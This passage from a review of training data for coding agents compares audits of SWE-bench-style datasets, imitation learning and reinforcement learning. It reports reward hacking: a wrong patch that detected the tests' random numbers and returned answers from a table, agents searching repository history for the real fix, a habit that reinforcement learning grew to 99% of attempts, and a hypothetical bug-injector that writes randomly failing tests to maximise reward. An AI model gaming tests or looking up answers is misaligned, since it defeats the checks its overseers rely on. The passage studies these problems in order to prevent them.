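| Rejected, tests too strict | 8.0% | 23.1% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Rejected, tests off target | 0.8% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Rejected, gold patch does not fully fix the issue | 2.7% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.2% |

SWE-rebench V2 is the only one of the three in which people wrote both the issue text and the tests, and it lost the most tasks. One person reported a problem and another fixed it later, perhaps along with other things, so the issue text may not cover everything the tests check. The model-written issue texts of R2E-Gym and Scale-SWE agree more often with the fix and its tests. Among kept tasks, 12% in Scale-SWE needed a rewritten issue text, compared with 27% in SWE-rebench V2. But tests can accept wrong patches even when the issue text mentions everything they check, and Scale-SWE has the largest share of these loose tests.

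The comparison makes model-written issue texts look better than they are in one respect, because none of its three questions covers whether the text reveals the fix, as generated texts sometimes do.

SWE-rebench V2 used three language models to filter out unclear issues. Badertdinov and colleagues tested such judges against OpenAI's human ratings of SWE-bench tasks. With the prompt they chose, 83% of the issues that a judge flagged were unclear according to the human ratings, but the judge flagged only 10% of all the unclear issues. The team also had a model label finished tasks for faults such as tests that require a name that isn't in the issue. In one attempt per task, GLM-4.7 solved 28% of a sample labelled clean and 4% of a similar sample labelled faulty.

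### Audits of other datasets

People also wrote all the issue texts and tests in SWE-Gym. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge each check in SWE-Gym's fail-to-pass tests. When either model suspected that a check was unfair, both wrote alternative patches that followed the issue text, and the check counted as unfair only if the tests rejected one of these patches. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects a correct fix. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the issue does not ask for.

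The comparable share in SWE-rebench V2 is about 32%, counting the tasks with strict tests and those whose issue text Liu and colleagues' agent rewrote. The two figures don't show that one dataset is worse, because SWE-Gym had no filter for unclear issues and Zhang and colleagues searched more closely. Zhang and colleagues may also have flagged too many checks. Two of them reviewed 45 flagged checks without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed in 33 cases that the issue text and the code didn't determine the behavior being checked.

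Vague issue texts and tests that reject correct fixes can both make an easy task look hard. Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 tasks and had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each one eight times. Among the tasks it never solved, 74% had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, adding one sentence to the issue text raised successes from zero to seven out of eight.

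Neither of these audits covers injected bugs. Rajan examined SWE-smith, using the successful trajectories that Yang and colleagues had kept for fine-tuning. A model wrote a short script for each task that ran the patch and the gold fix on the same inputs. If the results differed on a case that the issue describes, models reviewed the difference and set aside harmless ones, such as a change in formatting. Rajan repeated this for two other collections:

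- **SWE-smith, injected bugs:** 6.9% of 873 passing patches were wrong. A second reviewing model judged more of them wrong, and 10.5% were wrong according to at least one of the two.
- **R2E-Gym, human code changes with model-written issue texts:** 5.4% of 485.
- **Open-SWE-Traces, NVIDIA's collection of trajectories on SWE-rebench V2 tasks:** 2.3% of 384.

Mined tasks rank better, but the collections used different teacher models, and Rajan's method for the third was stricter. One wrong SWE-smith patch checked for the random numbers the test used and returned answers from a prepared table. In 15 other SWE-smith tasks, the model-written issue text did not match the gold fix, and the patch followed the issue text more closely than the gold fix did.

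These shares are much smaller than the 30% in the Arctic-SWE audit because they measure something else. Liu and colleagues counted the tasks in which a wrong patch could pass, and Rajan counted the wrong patches among those that passed. A strong teacher usually repairs the code properly even when the tests would accept a wrong patch, so loose tests do less harm to imitation learning. Weaker models more often submit wrong patches that pass. Zhang and colleagues found that 26% of 1,854 different passing patches by Qwen3.5-9B broke something that had worked before. Reinforcement learning starts from such a model and makes any patch that passes more likely, including the wrong ones.

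### Do better tests train better agents?

Liu and colleagues ran two reinforcement-learning experiments with Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, changing only the training tasks. Each training step used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. They counted a task as mastered and stopped using it when all eight attempts succeeded.

In the first experiment, they trained one copy of the model on the 7,500 tasks they had kept and another on 7,500 tasks that had passed the usual check. The second set drew on the three datasets in the same proportions but used the original issue texts. The audit had rejected all of its tasks except 657, which were included because R2E-Gym had too few rejected tasks. The first copy scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where the two were compared. It also learned its own training tasks faster, mastering 35.3% of them by step 250, compared with 23.8%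 for the second copy, which kept attempting tasks that it could probably never solve.

The second experiment used the tasks with loose tests, which the audit had set aside. An agent tightened the existing tests or added new ones. Each new check had to follow from the issue text or from established behaviour of the project, and the final tests had to accept the gold patch and reject the old code. The agent succeeded on 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks. One of these is from doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code in documentation files. The task was to make it accept whole folders. Users can set their own file extensions, but a patch that recognized only two common ones passed the original tests. The new tests include a custom extension and reject this patch.

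Liu and colleagues then trained two copies of the model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened tests. The copy trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the other never scored above 55.5% through step 350. But the copy trained with the strengthened tests mastered fewer of its training tasks, 29.0% by step 250 against 40.9%.

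Part of the 40.9% was false mastery, where wrong solutions passed loose tests. For example, if the tests for `split_bill` are loose, all eight attempts might pass by adding one cent to the first share. The task then counts as mastered and drops out of training, but the model has learned nothing from it because all eight attempts earned the same reward. If only some attempts use the shortcut, they earn as much as the correct ones, so the shortcut becomes more likely. Adding a test that splits 1,001 cents makes the shortcut fail. The model then takes longer to master the task, but it learns a correct solution, which also helps on new tasks.

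The share of mastered tasks therefore can't show which training set is better, because it was higher for the better set in the first experiment and lower in the second. Comparing the sets requires a score on separate tasks.

Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons once. They estimate that runs of the same recipe vary by about two points, so the gap in the second experiment is probably real, though its size is uncertain. They checked the strengthened tests against the gold patch and the old code, but not against other correct solutions, so some of these tests may be too strict. Imperfect tests don't prevent learning, since the same training recipe took the model from 47.4% to 62.0% on unmodified R2E-Gym tasks.

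Zhang and colleagues repeated each run three times, using the 9-billion-parameter model and much smaller sets of 512 tasks. They compared original SWE-Gym tasks with audited ones of similar difficulty. They also tried a low-effort filter that many teams use, which drops tasks the model never solves, and a version of the audited set with extra tests to catch wrong patches.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
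|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks gained 2.4 and 2.7 points over training on the original ones. Filtering out tasks on which every attempt fails brought no such gain, because those tasks have almost no influence on training. Most of the damage comes from unfair tasks that the model solves occasionally. One pandas task requires a warning when users pass data in an outdated way but doesn't specify the wording, and the hidden test accepts only the exact sentence that the developers wrote. In one round of training, all eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed. This pushed the model towards guessing the wording, which had nothing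 to do with solving the problem. About a fifth of the rounds that influenced training came from unfair tasks of this kind.

The extra tests made no measurable difference, which seems to contradict the second Arctic-SWE experiment. But Zhang and colleagues added tests to only 143 of the 512 tasks, and these caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for every task in their set, which they had chosen because the tests were loose. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so they may miss an improvement. The evidence for removing unfair tests comes from repeated runs, so for now it is stronger than the evidence for adding stricter ones.

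An audit is cheap compared with building the environments. Zhang and colleagues report model costs of at least $1.30 per task, excluding GPT's longer runs, while OpenSWE's environments cost about $20 each. But models write poor tests without supervision. Rajan asked a model to write tests that block particular wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 usable tests (61.9%) also rejected the gold patch. A second model judged whether the tests worked, and it was right in only about half of the cases that could be checked by running them. When Rajan ran every new test on both patches and kept only those that accepted the gold patch and rejected the wrong one, 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's data had a working test.

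### Answers left in the environment

Even fair tests give a misleading grade if the agent can look up the answer. The container for a mined task often includes the project's complete history, including the real fix and other changes that developers made after the task's version. If the bug was injected, an agent can find the solution in the version of the code from before the injection.

Tao and colleagues noticed their teacher model doing this while it recorded trajectories for SWE-Lego. For mined tasks, they removed everything in the history dated after the issue. For injected bugs, they removed the whole history and left a single copy of the damaged code. The teacher's success rate on 100 tasks fell only slightly, from 31% to 30%, but benchmark scores fell more. On SWE-bench Verified, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% in older containers that still held the later history and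 52.6% in the corrected ones. Their 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 44.4% to 42.2%.

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap on SWE-bench Pro, whose containers still included the later history. Qwen3.8-27B solved 39 of 60 trials with access to the history and the internet, and 30 with neither. It had looked up the answer in 19 of the 39 successes, mostly in the history. It solved the other 20 without a lookup, ten fewer than in the closed setting, so it could probably have solved about half of the 19 by itself. Counting the lookups therefore overstates how much they inflate a score, and the closed setting gives a better measure.

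Reinforcement learning strengthens the habit of looking up answers, because doing so earns the reward. When Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing the repository history, the share of its attempts that searched the history beyond the task's version rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. A lab can correct an inflated benchmark score by closing the environment and testing again, but a model that has learned to search for answers needs new training. The habit may also lead to broader misbehavior, as learning to cheat in coding environments did in research that Rajan cites.

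The remedy is to remove the history from every container before the agent starts, and to block internet access, since the fix is usually public. Both steps need checking. The removal can fail without an error message, and Liu and colleagues noticed only after 240 steps of one run that the history was still there. Blocking the internet also makes a few tasks impossible to grade, including nine in SWE-bench Verified whose tests contact outside websites. After taking both steps, Liu and colleagues found no lookups in 60 trials.

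## Which tasks teach more when a model imitates recorded solutions?

To find out which tasks teach more, researchers need to train the same student on trajectories from different kinds of task, with the same teacher, harness and number of trajectories. Few comparisons meet all these conditions. The early ones, from 2025, mostly found small differences between mined and generated tasks. A larger one from November 2026 found big differences between datasets, but neither mined nor generated sets were consistently better.

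### Reversed fixes, rewritten functions and planted bugs

Yang and colleagues ran many of the early experiments, using SWE-smith. To compare their injected bugs with two older training sets, they picked 1,000 tasks at random, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt 800 of them and GPT-4o the other 200, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 500 successful trajectories. The model solved 28.2% of SWE-bench Verified. They report that this is 8.2 points more than a model trained on about as many trajectories from SWE-Gym, and 0.7 points more than one trained on R2E-Gym. (The published SWE-Gym score is 20.6%, which would make the first gap 7.6 points.)

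SWE-smith's lead over R2E-Gym is only three or four tasks out of 500, which is too small to be meaningful. Its lead over SWE-Gym is probably real, but the kind of bug may not be the cause, because the two comparisons differ in other ways. Yang and colleagues ran their model in the SWE-agent harness, while Pan and colleagues used OpenHands. SWE-smith also covers 128 projects, compared with 11 in SWE-Gym.

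A second experiment avoids these problems because all its tasks come from SWE-smith. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 bugs from each of four of their strategies for creating bugs, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them all, and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful trajectories from each strategy.

| How the bug was made | Successful trajectories from 1,000 tasks | Student's score on SWE-bench Verified |
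|---|---|---|
| Reversing a real pull request | 557 | 9.2% (± 1.7) |
| Having a model rewrite a function | 507 | 8.8% (± 1.7) |
| Applying a fixed rule | 745 | 8.6% (± 1.8) |
| Asking a model to plant a bug | 802 | 5.7% (± 1.5) |

The top three scores are within 0.6 points, or three tasks, of each other, and the margins of error are about three times as wide, so the experiment can't rank these three strategies. Planted bugs did worse. Their range (4.2% to 7.2%) is entirely below that of reversed pull requests (7.5% to 10.9%), though it just touches the ranges of the other two strategies.

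Planted bugs were also the easiest for the teacher, but that can't fully explain why they taught less, since the rule-based bugs were nearly as easy and taught as much as the harder ones. *SWE-at-Scale* found that models asked to plant bugs tend to repeat themselves, and this lack of variety may be the real problem.

Because of this result, Yang and colleagues ran the teacher on all their reversed pull requests and rewritten functions, then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a final set of 5,016 trajectories. The model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, the best score for an open model of its size in April 2025. Tao and colleagues later tried reversing pull requests for SWE-Lego and judged the results worse than ordinary mined tasks, so they mined their real tasks in the usual way. Reversed pull requests may therefore be among the best generated tasks but still worse than mined ones.

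### Does the wording of the issue matter?

The same project offers the most direct test of whether an issue text needs a human author. Yang and colleagues took 600 reversed pull requests, for which the original GitHub issue text existed, and gave the teacher four different versions of the request. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 259 successful trajectories from each version:

- **The original issue text:** 7.8% (± 1.8)
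- **Issue text written by a model:** 7.7% (± 1.5)
- **The code of a fail-to-pass test and its output:** 7.3% (± 1.9)
- **A fixed template:** 6.4% (± 1.5)

The generated text did as well as the original, but the margins of error are so wide that even the fixed template may be no worse. The students' behaviour differed more clearly than their scores. The model trained on generated issue texts tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of the 500 benchmark tasks. The model trained on test code did so in only 127, because the test code had already given its teacher a way to reproduce the bug and the teacher skipped that step. The teacher's trajectories contained 31% fewer distinct actions with the fixed template than with generated text.

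The result applies to a weak student given very little training. It also doesn't show what happens when the issue text and the tests disagree, because the student trains only on successful trajectories.

### Hard tasks are not better teachers

Yang and colleagues also expected hard tasks to be more useful. They trained a model on OpenAI reviewers' ratings of SWE-bench tasks to sort tasks by how long a person would need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.6% of the easy tasks, 41.0% of the medium ones and 17.0% of the hard ones, so the ratings reflect difficulty at least in part. The team then made four sets of 500 successful trajectories with rising average difficulty. Students trained on these sets scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no trend.

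The difficulty model assigned the right level to only 68% of the tasks it was tested on, which would obscure a small effect, but a large one should still have shown up. *POSEIDON* (2026), which describes training environments for scientific agents, also reports that harder tasks were harder to solve but no better for training. If so, easy tasks are the better choice, because at the rates above, collecting 500 successes takes about 850 attempts on easy tasks and 2,900 on hard ones.

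But tasks can be too easy. Song and colleagues had two teacher models attempt each task between 3 and 12 times, and kept only tasks with both successes and failures. A model trained on the successful trajectories from these tasks solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained on a random sample of all successful trajectories. Neither training set included tasks that the teachers never solved, so the gain must come from dropping the tasks they always solved. Yang and colleagues had a similar concern and used at most three trajectories per task.

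This filter, together with some checks on format and length, kept 7,157 of the 10,861 successful trajectories from SWE-rebench but only 2,462 of the 18,398 from R2E-Gym. Song and colleagues also collected 17,901 successful trajectories from SWE-smith, but list none of them in their final training set.

### More projects help

Training on a wider range of projects helps more consistently. Yang and colleagues trained models on trajectories from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, all from rule-based bugs. Each model trained on 700 trajectories, so any gain comes from the variety alone. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories, so going from 50 to 100 helps about as much as going from 4 to 8.

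Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *HYBRID-GYM* with a simpler exercise, in which an agent reads a description and has to find the matching function. A model learned more from 500 trajectories when each came from a different project than when all came from seven large ones. Taking every trajectory from the 12 projects in SWE-bench did not help. This is surprising because training on bugs from one of those projects, SymPy, raised the score of Yang and colleagues' model on that project. Finding functions may teach a model little about how a particular project works. Xie and colleagues measured these effects on only 50 easy benchmark tasks, so each task accounts for two percentage points of the score.

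Mined sets usually cover far more projects than injected ones, so at equal numbers of trajectories they should have an advantage unrelated to how realistic their bugs are.

### Mixing the two kinds

Tao and colleagues built SWE-Lego on the idea that mined and injected tasks complement each other, because mined tasks are complex but scarce and injected tasks are simple but plentiful. To test this, they kept the set of repositories fixed and added increasing numbers of injected bugs per repository to the mined tasks. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of injected bugs, whatever the number of repositories.

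The experiment shows that injected bugs are worth adding, but not whether mixing itself helps, because each addition also increased the number of trajectories. The teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, produced 5,010 valid trajectories from 18,409 mined tasks and 9,100 from 13,710 injected ones, so adding the injected bugs nearly tripled the training data.

An increase of that size should help whatever the tasks are. Yang and colleagues' score rose from 28.2% with 500 trajectories to 40.2% with 5,016, although the teacher for the larger set was also better. Song and colleagues' score rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as they enlarged their training set to about 60,000 samples. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the set's size and began to level off at around 48,000 samples.

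Another result from Tao and colleagues also suggests that the quantity of data matters. They added 4,000 failed trajectories in which the teacher had found the right file but not repaired the bug, and the score of their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 41.0% to 42.2%. If failed attempts help a little, successful repairs of artificial bugs should help too. A fair test of mixing would compare 5,000 trajectories on mined bugs with a set of 2,500 on mined bugs and 2,500 on artificial ones. The BugPilot experiments come closest. Sonwane and colleagues added about 1,200 trajectories from one source at a time, and the resulting scores differed by at most two points between sources.

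The need for more trajectories is still a good practical reason to inject bugs. At the rate above, getting 9,100 more trajectories from mined tasks would take about 33,000 more tasks, but the first SWE-rebench has only 21,336 in total.

SWE-Lego's final score is also partly due to its training method. Training Qwen3-32B on the dataset raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.2% to 48.8%, and two changes to the method raised it further to 52.6%. The larger gain came from leaving the teacher's mistaken tool calls out of what the student learns to imitate, and the rest came from training on short trajectories before long ones.

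### Projects written from nothing

SWE-Playground, the dataset in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, goes furthest from real software, because a model writes the projects as well as the tasks. The steps are:

1. A model proposes a project, such as a parser or a small database. The project must have several components, run from the command line and avoid libraries that would do the main work.
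2. The model breaks the project into phases, modules and tasks, each about the size of one pull request, and lists what the tests for each task should check.
3. An agent sets up the files, with empty functions and the instructions for a container.
4. Another agent writes the tests for one task, without planning how to solve it.
5. A further agent writes the code. It has to write its own checks first and may then look at the tests. The original tests are put back before grading, so editing them gains nothing.

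Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the project is complete. The finished project can then supply other kinds of task. For bug fixing, an agent plants a bug. For test writing, it also changes the existing tests so that they miss the bug, and the student has to write a test that catches it. For library building, a program empties every function and the agent has to rewrite them all.

The researchers collected 704 trajectories from 28 projects: 280 from building the projects, 213 from fixing bugs, 183 from writing tests and 28 from rebuilding libraries. They didn't run tests on the rebuilt libraries, because an agent would rarely have passed every test in one attempt.

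A 7-billion-parameter model trained on different parts of this collection gives the best evidence so far that variety in the kind of work helps:

| Trajectories used | Number | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Building projects | 280 | 8.6% |
| Fixing bugs | 213 | 11.0% |
| Building projects and fixing bugs | 493 | 11.0% |
| All four kinds | 704 | 17.0% |

Adding project-building trajectories to the bug-fixing ones more than doubled the total but did not change the benchmark score. Adding 211 trajectories of test writing and library building then raised the score by six points, or 30 tasks, although the benchmark contains neither kind of task. Test writing may help because an agent that can reproduce a bug can also tell when it has fixed it. These appear to be single training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

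### Skills without bugs

Xie and colleagues removed bug fixing altogether. They analysed successful trajectories on three kinds of real work and found that about 70% of the actions go into reasoning, looking around the repository and writing code, none of which requires the project to run. They designed four exercises to practise these skills. In the restaurant library, they would look like this:

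- **Finding a function.** The agent reads "divides a bill among guests", finds `split_bill` and adds a short description to it.
- **Finding the source of an issue.** The agent reads the complaint about the missing cent and leaves a comment, with a plan for the repair, in the right file.
- **Tracing dependencies.** The agent finds every function in the project that `split_bill` calls and adds a comment to each.
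- **Writing a function.** The agent fills in `split_bill` after a program has emptied it. Tests then check a copy of the function in a separate script.

The dataset has 4,470 trajectories from 762 repositories and needs only two containers, since the first three exercises never run the project's code. Preparing a task costs 0.07 cents.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 trajectories from the function-finding exercise raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 1.8% to 12.8%. Training the same model on the 491 trajectories of SWE-Gym, in which a teacher repairs real bugs, raised its score to 10.6%. The other three exercises gave scores between 6.4% and 9.6%. The comparison shows that much of what a weak model learns from bug-fixing trajectories has little to do with bugs. Shen and colleagues came to a similar view with SERA, where trajectories in which the teacher tidied code or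 improved documentation were as useful as those about bugs. The comparison with SWE-Gym doesn't show that finding functions is better training than fixing bugs, because Xie and colleagues used newer teachers than Pan and colleagues, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model. In SWT-Bench, an agent must write a test that reproduces a reported bug, and in Commit-0 it must build a library from scratch.

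| Training data | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Verified | Commit-0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| SWE-Playground | 704 | 31.2% | 16.2% | 14.0% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| Hybrid-Gym and SWE-Playground | 5,174 | 33.6% | 21.0% | 15.5% |

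The ranking of training sets depends on the benchmark. SWE-smith is well ahead on bug fixing, while SWE-Playground and Hybrid-Gym, which include no repairs of real bugs, are ahead on the other work. The model wrote tests less well after training on SWE-Gym or R2E-Gym than before. SWE-bench Verified consists of mined bug fixes, so it favours training sets that resemble them. Yang and colleagues gave this as the reason reversed pull requests did best in their experiment. A team that used only this benchmark would conclude that SWE-Playground is worse than R2E-Gym, which is true only for bug fixing.

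The rows differ in more than the tasks. The SWE-bench Verified scores for SWE-smith and R2E-Gym come from the original papers, which used other harnesses. The number of trajectories is also a poor measure of the amount of training, because their lengths differ. An average SWE-Playground trajectory has 39,121 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), compared with 13,795 for R2E-Gym, but R2E-Gym has more tokens in total (45.8 million against 27.5 million).

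### The teacher can matter more than the task

Successful attempts at the same tasks can have very different effects on a student model, depending on which model produced them. Xie and colleagues had several teacher models find the source of an issue. Students learned well from Claude and Qwen3-235B, but trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini made a student worse than before. o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one turn and used a tool in the next, and students that copied it kept reasoning without ever using a tool. The same trajectories became useful when the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it.

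*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) holds the teacher, the harness and the student's training fixed and compares four ways of making trajectories. The best one led to scores up to 10.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than keeping every attempt that passes the tests. Leaving out the teacher's mistaken tool calls, which had added about two points in Tao and colleagues' experiments, added little here.

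Gaps of this size are larger than most gaps between kinds of task, so a comparison in which the teachers differ is weak evidence about the tasks. SWE-Next's lead over R2E-Gym, for example, almost vanished when Liang and colleagues used the same teacher for both.

### A stronger student learns less

The students in most of these experiments could solve very few tasks before training, and almost any practice helped them. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) tests a much stronger student, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which already solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used the same teacher to collect about 11,000 trajectories from each of six public datasets, cleaned them all the same way, and evaluated all the students in the same harness, Claude Code. Besides SWE-bench Verified, the table shows SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks of the same type; SWE-bench Multilingual;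 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

| Training data | Kind | Verified | Pro | Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65.8% | 42.4% | 59.7% | 33.7% |
| SWE-rebench | Mined | 68.8% | 42.0% | 59.0% | 29.2% |
| OpenSWE | Mined, some tests by a model | 64.6% | 40.5% | 57.0% | 37.1% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Mined | 62.4% | 36.8% | 54.0% | 33.7% |
| R2E-Gym | Human change, issue text by a model | 62.0% | 40.5% | 59.7% | 29.2% |
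| SWE-smith | Injected | 59.4% | 39.0% | 55.3% | 31.5% |
| Scale-SWE | Mined, issue text and tests by a model | 56.2% | 40.9% | 51.3% | 29.2% |

Five of the six datasets lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified, and none raised it on SWE-bench Pro. A score near 65% on 500 tasks has a sampling error of about two points, so SWE-rebench's three-point gain could be due to chance. The losses of six points for SWE-smith and almost ten for Scale-SWE are less likely to be. The student model may have had little left to learn from ordinary bug fixes, and may have lost some useful behavior by imitating another model.

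Mined tasks come both first and last in the table, and SWE-smith is near the bottom. The two versions of SWE-rebench are 6.4 points apart, though the same team made both from human-written issues and fixes. V2 covers 20 languages, yet the model trained on it did worse on the multilingual benchmark than the one trained on SWE-smith's Python bugs. The label "real" or "synthetic" therefore doesn't explain which datasets work better for this student. The order also conflicts with that of Fu and colleagues, whose models did much better with their own OpenSWE than with the first SWE-rebench, by 12 points at 32 billion parameters.

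The researchers' own dataset, RepoFactory, did better than all six. In each task, the model writes a whole Python project from a specification, and the result must pass a real project's tests. An agent revises each task in up to 12 rounds, first repairing tasks that can't be graded properly and then making the project larger or its parts more dependent on one another. Training on 10,947 trajectories from these tasks raised the student's score from 65.8% to 72.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 23.8% to 46.4% on NL2Repo, a benchmark with the same type of task. Without the revisions, the scores were 70.9% and 41.3%.

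Larger tasks seem to help because they give the student more to imitate. When the researchers made the projects bigger over successive rounds and took 2,000 trajectories from each stage, the trajectories became longer and the score on NL2Repo rose from 30.2% to 32.9%. Making the parts more dependent on one another also raised the score, to 32.5%, although those trajectories became shorter. Xie and colleagues also found that the longest quarter of their trajectories taught far more than the same number of short ones. This is compatible with the finding that hard bugs teach no more than easy ones, since a bug can be hard to solve without requiring much work.

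RepoFactory's developers chose and ran the comparison themselves, apparently once per dataset, and the other datasets did not go through similar rounds of revision. But the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from tasks in which the agent never repairs an existing project, so the best training tasks for a bug-fixing benchmark need not be bug fixes.

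## Which tasks teach more under reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so a task's value depends on how hard it is for the model being trained and changes as the model improves. In imitation learning, a model can learn even from a task it could never solve, because a teacher supplies the solution.

### Groups of attempts that teach nothing

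Suppose a model makes G attempts at a task and each one succeeds with probability q. All of them succeed with probability q^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^G. Either way the group gives no signal, and the chance of this is

q^G + (1 − q)^G.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate how often a group of eight attempts teaches the model nothing because all eight succeed or all eight fail. If the model solves a task one time in ten, the chance is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it solves the task one time in twenty, the chance is 66%. The table covers other success rates and groups of four, which need less computing.

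| Chance that one attempt succeeds | No signal, groups of 4 | No signal, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% |
| 30% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 13% | 1% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |

A task that the model solves nine times in ten wastes as many groups as one that it solves one time in ten.

Real training sets mix tasks of very different difficulty, so more attempts are wasted than the average success rate suggests. Liu and colleagues measured this while training the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on R2E-Gym. Over the first 127 updates, 51.6% of attempts were in groups of eight that gave no training signal because all eight attempts failed (about two thirds of these groups) or all eight succeeded (the rest). If every task had been equally hard, the share would have been about 1.4%. It was higher because the model solved many tasks nearly always or almost never.

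A team can reduce the number of groups without signal by dropping tasks. Liu and colleagues retired mastered tasks, as well as any task on which all eight attempts failed three times in a row. With this rule, the share of attempts in groups without signal fell from 49.4% in the first 100 updates to 19.6% in updates 401 to 500.

A small model can forget solved tasks once they are retired, though. In a longer run on their audited tasks, Liu and colleagues retested the 4-billion-parameter model on tasks it had mastered and no longer saw. Its average reward on these tasks fell from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. Its score on SWE-bench Verified had peaked at step 250 and dropped by 8.6 points over the next 200 steps. A 9-billion-parameter model trained in nearly the same way kept its average reward at about 0.97, so the larger model seems to have had enough capacity for both old and new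 skills.

Another remedy is partial credit. Mehta and colleagues reward an attempt with the share of checks for the requested behaviour that it passes, and give it zero if it breaks any pass-to-pass test. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 such checks earns 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 older tests earns nothing, so the model can't gain by breaking old behaviour to add new behaviour. When no attempt in a group solves the whole task, the rewards can still show which came closest. This only works if the tests check several separate requirements, so a mined task with a single fail-to-pass test can't give partial credit.

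The remaining option is to supply tasks of the right difficulty. For mined tasks this means filtering. The team runs the model several times on each task, keeps those with mixed results, and repeats the process as the model improves. Generated tasks can be tuned instead, since a program or a model can plant a harder bug or reword the issue text and try again. (Someone could reword the issue text of a mined task too, but the task would then be partly generated.)

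### Models that set their own tasks

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, the model in training makes the tasks as well as solving them. The researchers, most of them at Meta, start with containers that hold a project and its dependencies. They supply no issue texts and no information about the tests. One model then plays two roles:

1. As the injector, it works out how to run the project's tests, breaks the code, and deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage.
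2. A program checks the result. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail on the broken code, and every changed file must contribute to the failure.
3. As the solver, the model gets the broken project and the deleted tests, which take the place of an issue text. It makes several attempts at a repair, and the original tests grade them.

In the restaurant library, the injector might delete the body of `split_bill`, the receipt code that depends on it, and the test that splits 1,000 cents. The solver would get the deleted test and have to rebuild both pieces of code. If its repair fails, the broken code can become a new bug for another attempt.

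How much the solver learns depends a lot on the injector's instructions. When simply asked for bugs, the injector settled into one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. Telling the injector to remove large pieces of code worked better. The best results came from mixing such removals with bugs made by undoing earlier changes in the project's history, so the most effective version of self-play still drew on work by human developers.

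Self-play raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. The same model, trained in the same containers on human-made tasks with issue texts and tests, scored lower on both benchmarks throughout training. This is one of the few controlled comparisons of human-made and generated tasks under reinforcement learning. It doesn't isolate the effect of task origin, because self-play also gives the model practice at creating bugs and a fresh supply of them. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that kept making new ones.

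The researchers tried to steer the injector towards bugs of useful difficulty. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the injector earns

- −1 if the bug fails the checks,
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

A bug that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.775, and one repaired in four of eight gets 0.1. But this reward worked hardly any better than one based only on whether the bug passed the checks. The researchers suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy, and that a single number gives the injector little information about what made a bug hard.

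They also argue that a very capable injector would eventually stop being useful for training. It could write a test that fails at random, with whatever probability earns it the most reward, and the solver would learn nothing from it. They recommend keeping the injector close to its original instructions and giving it a wide range of real code to work on.

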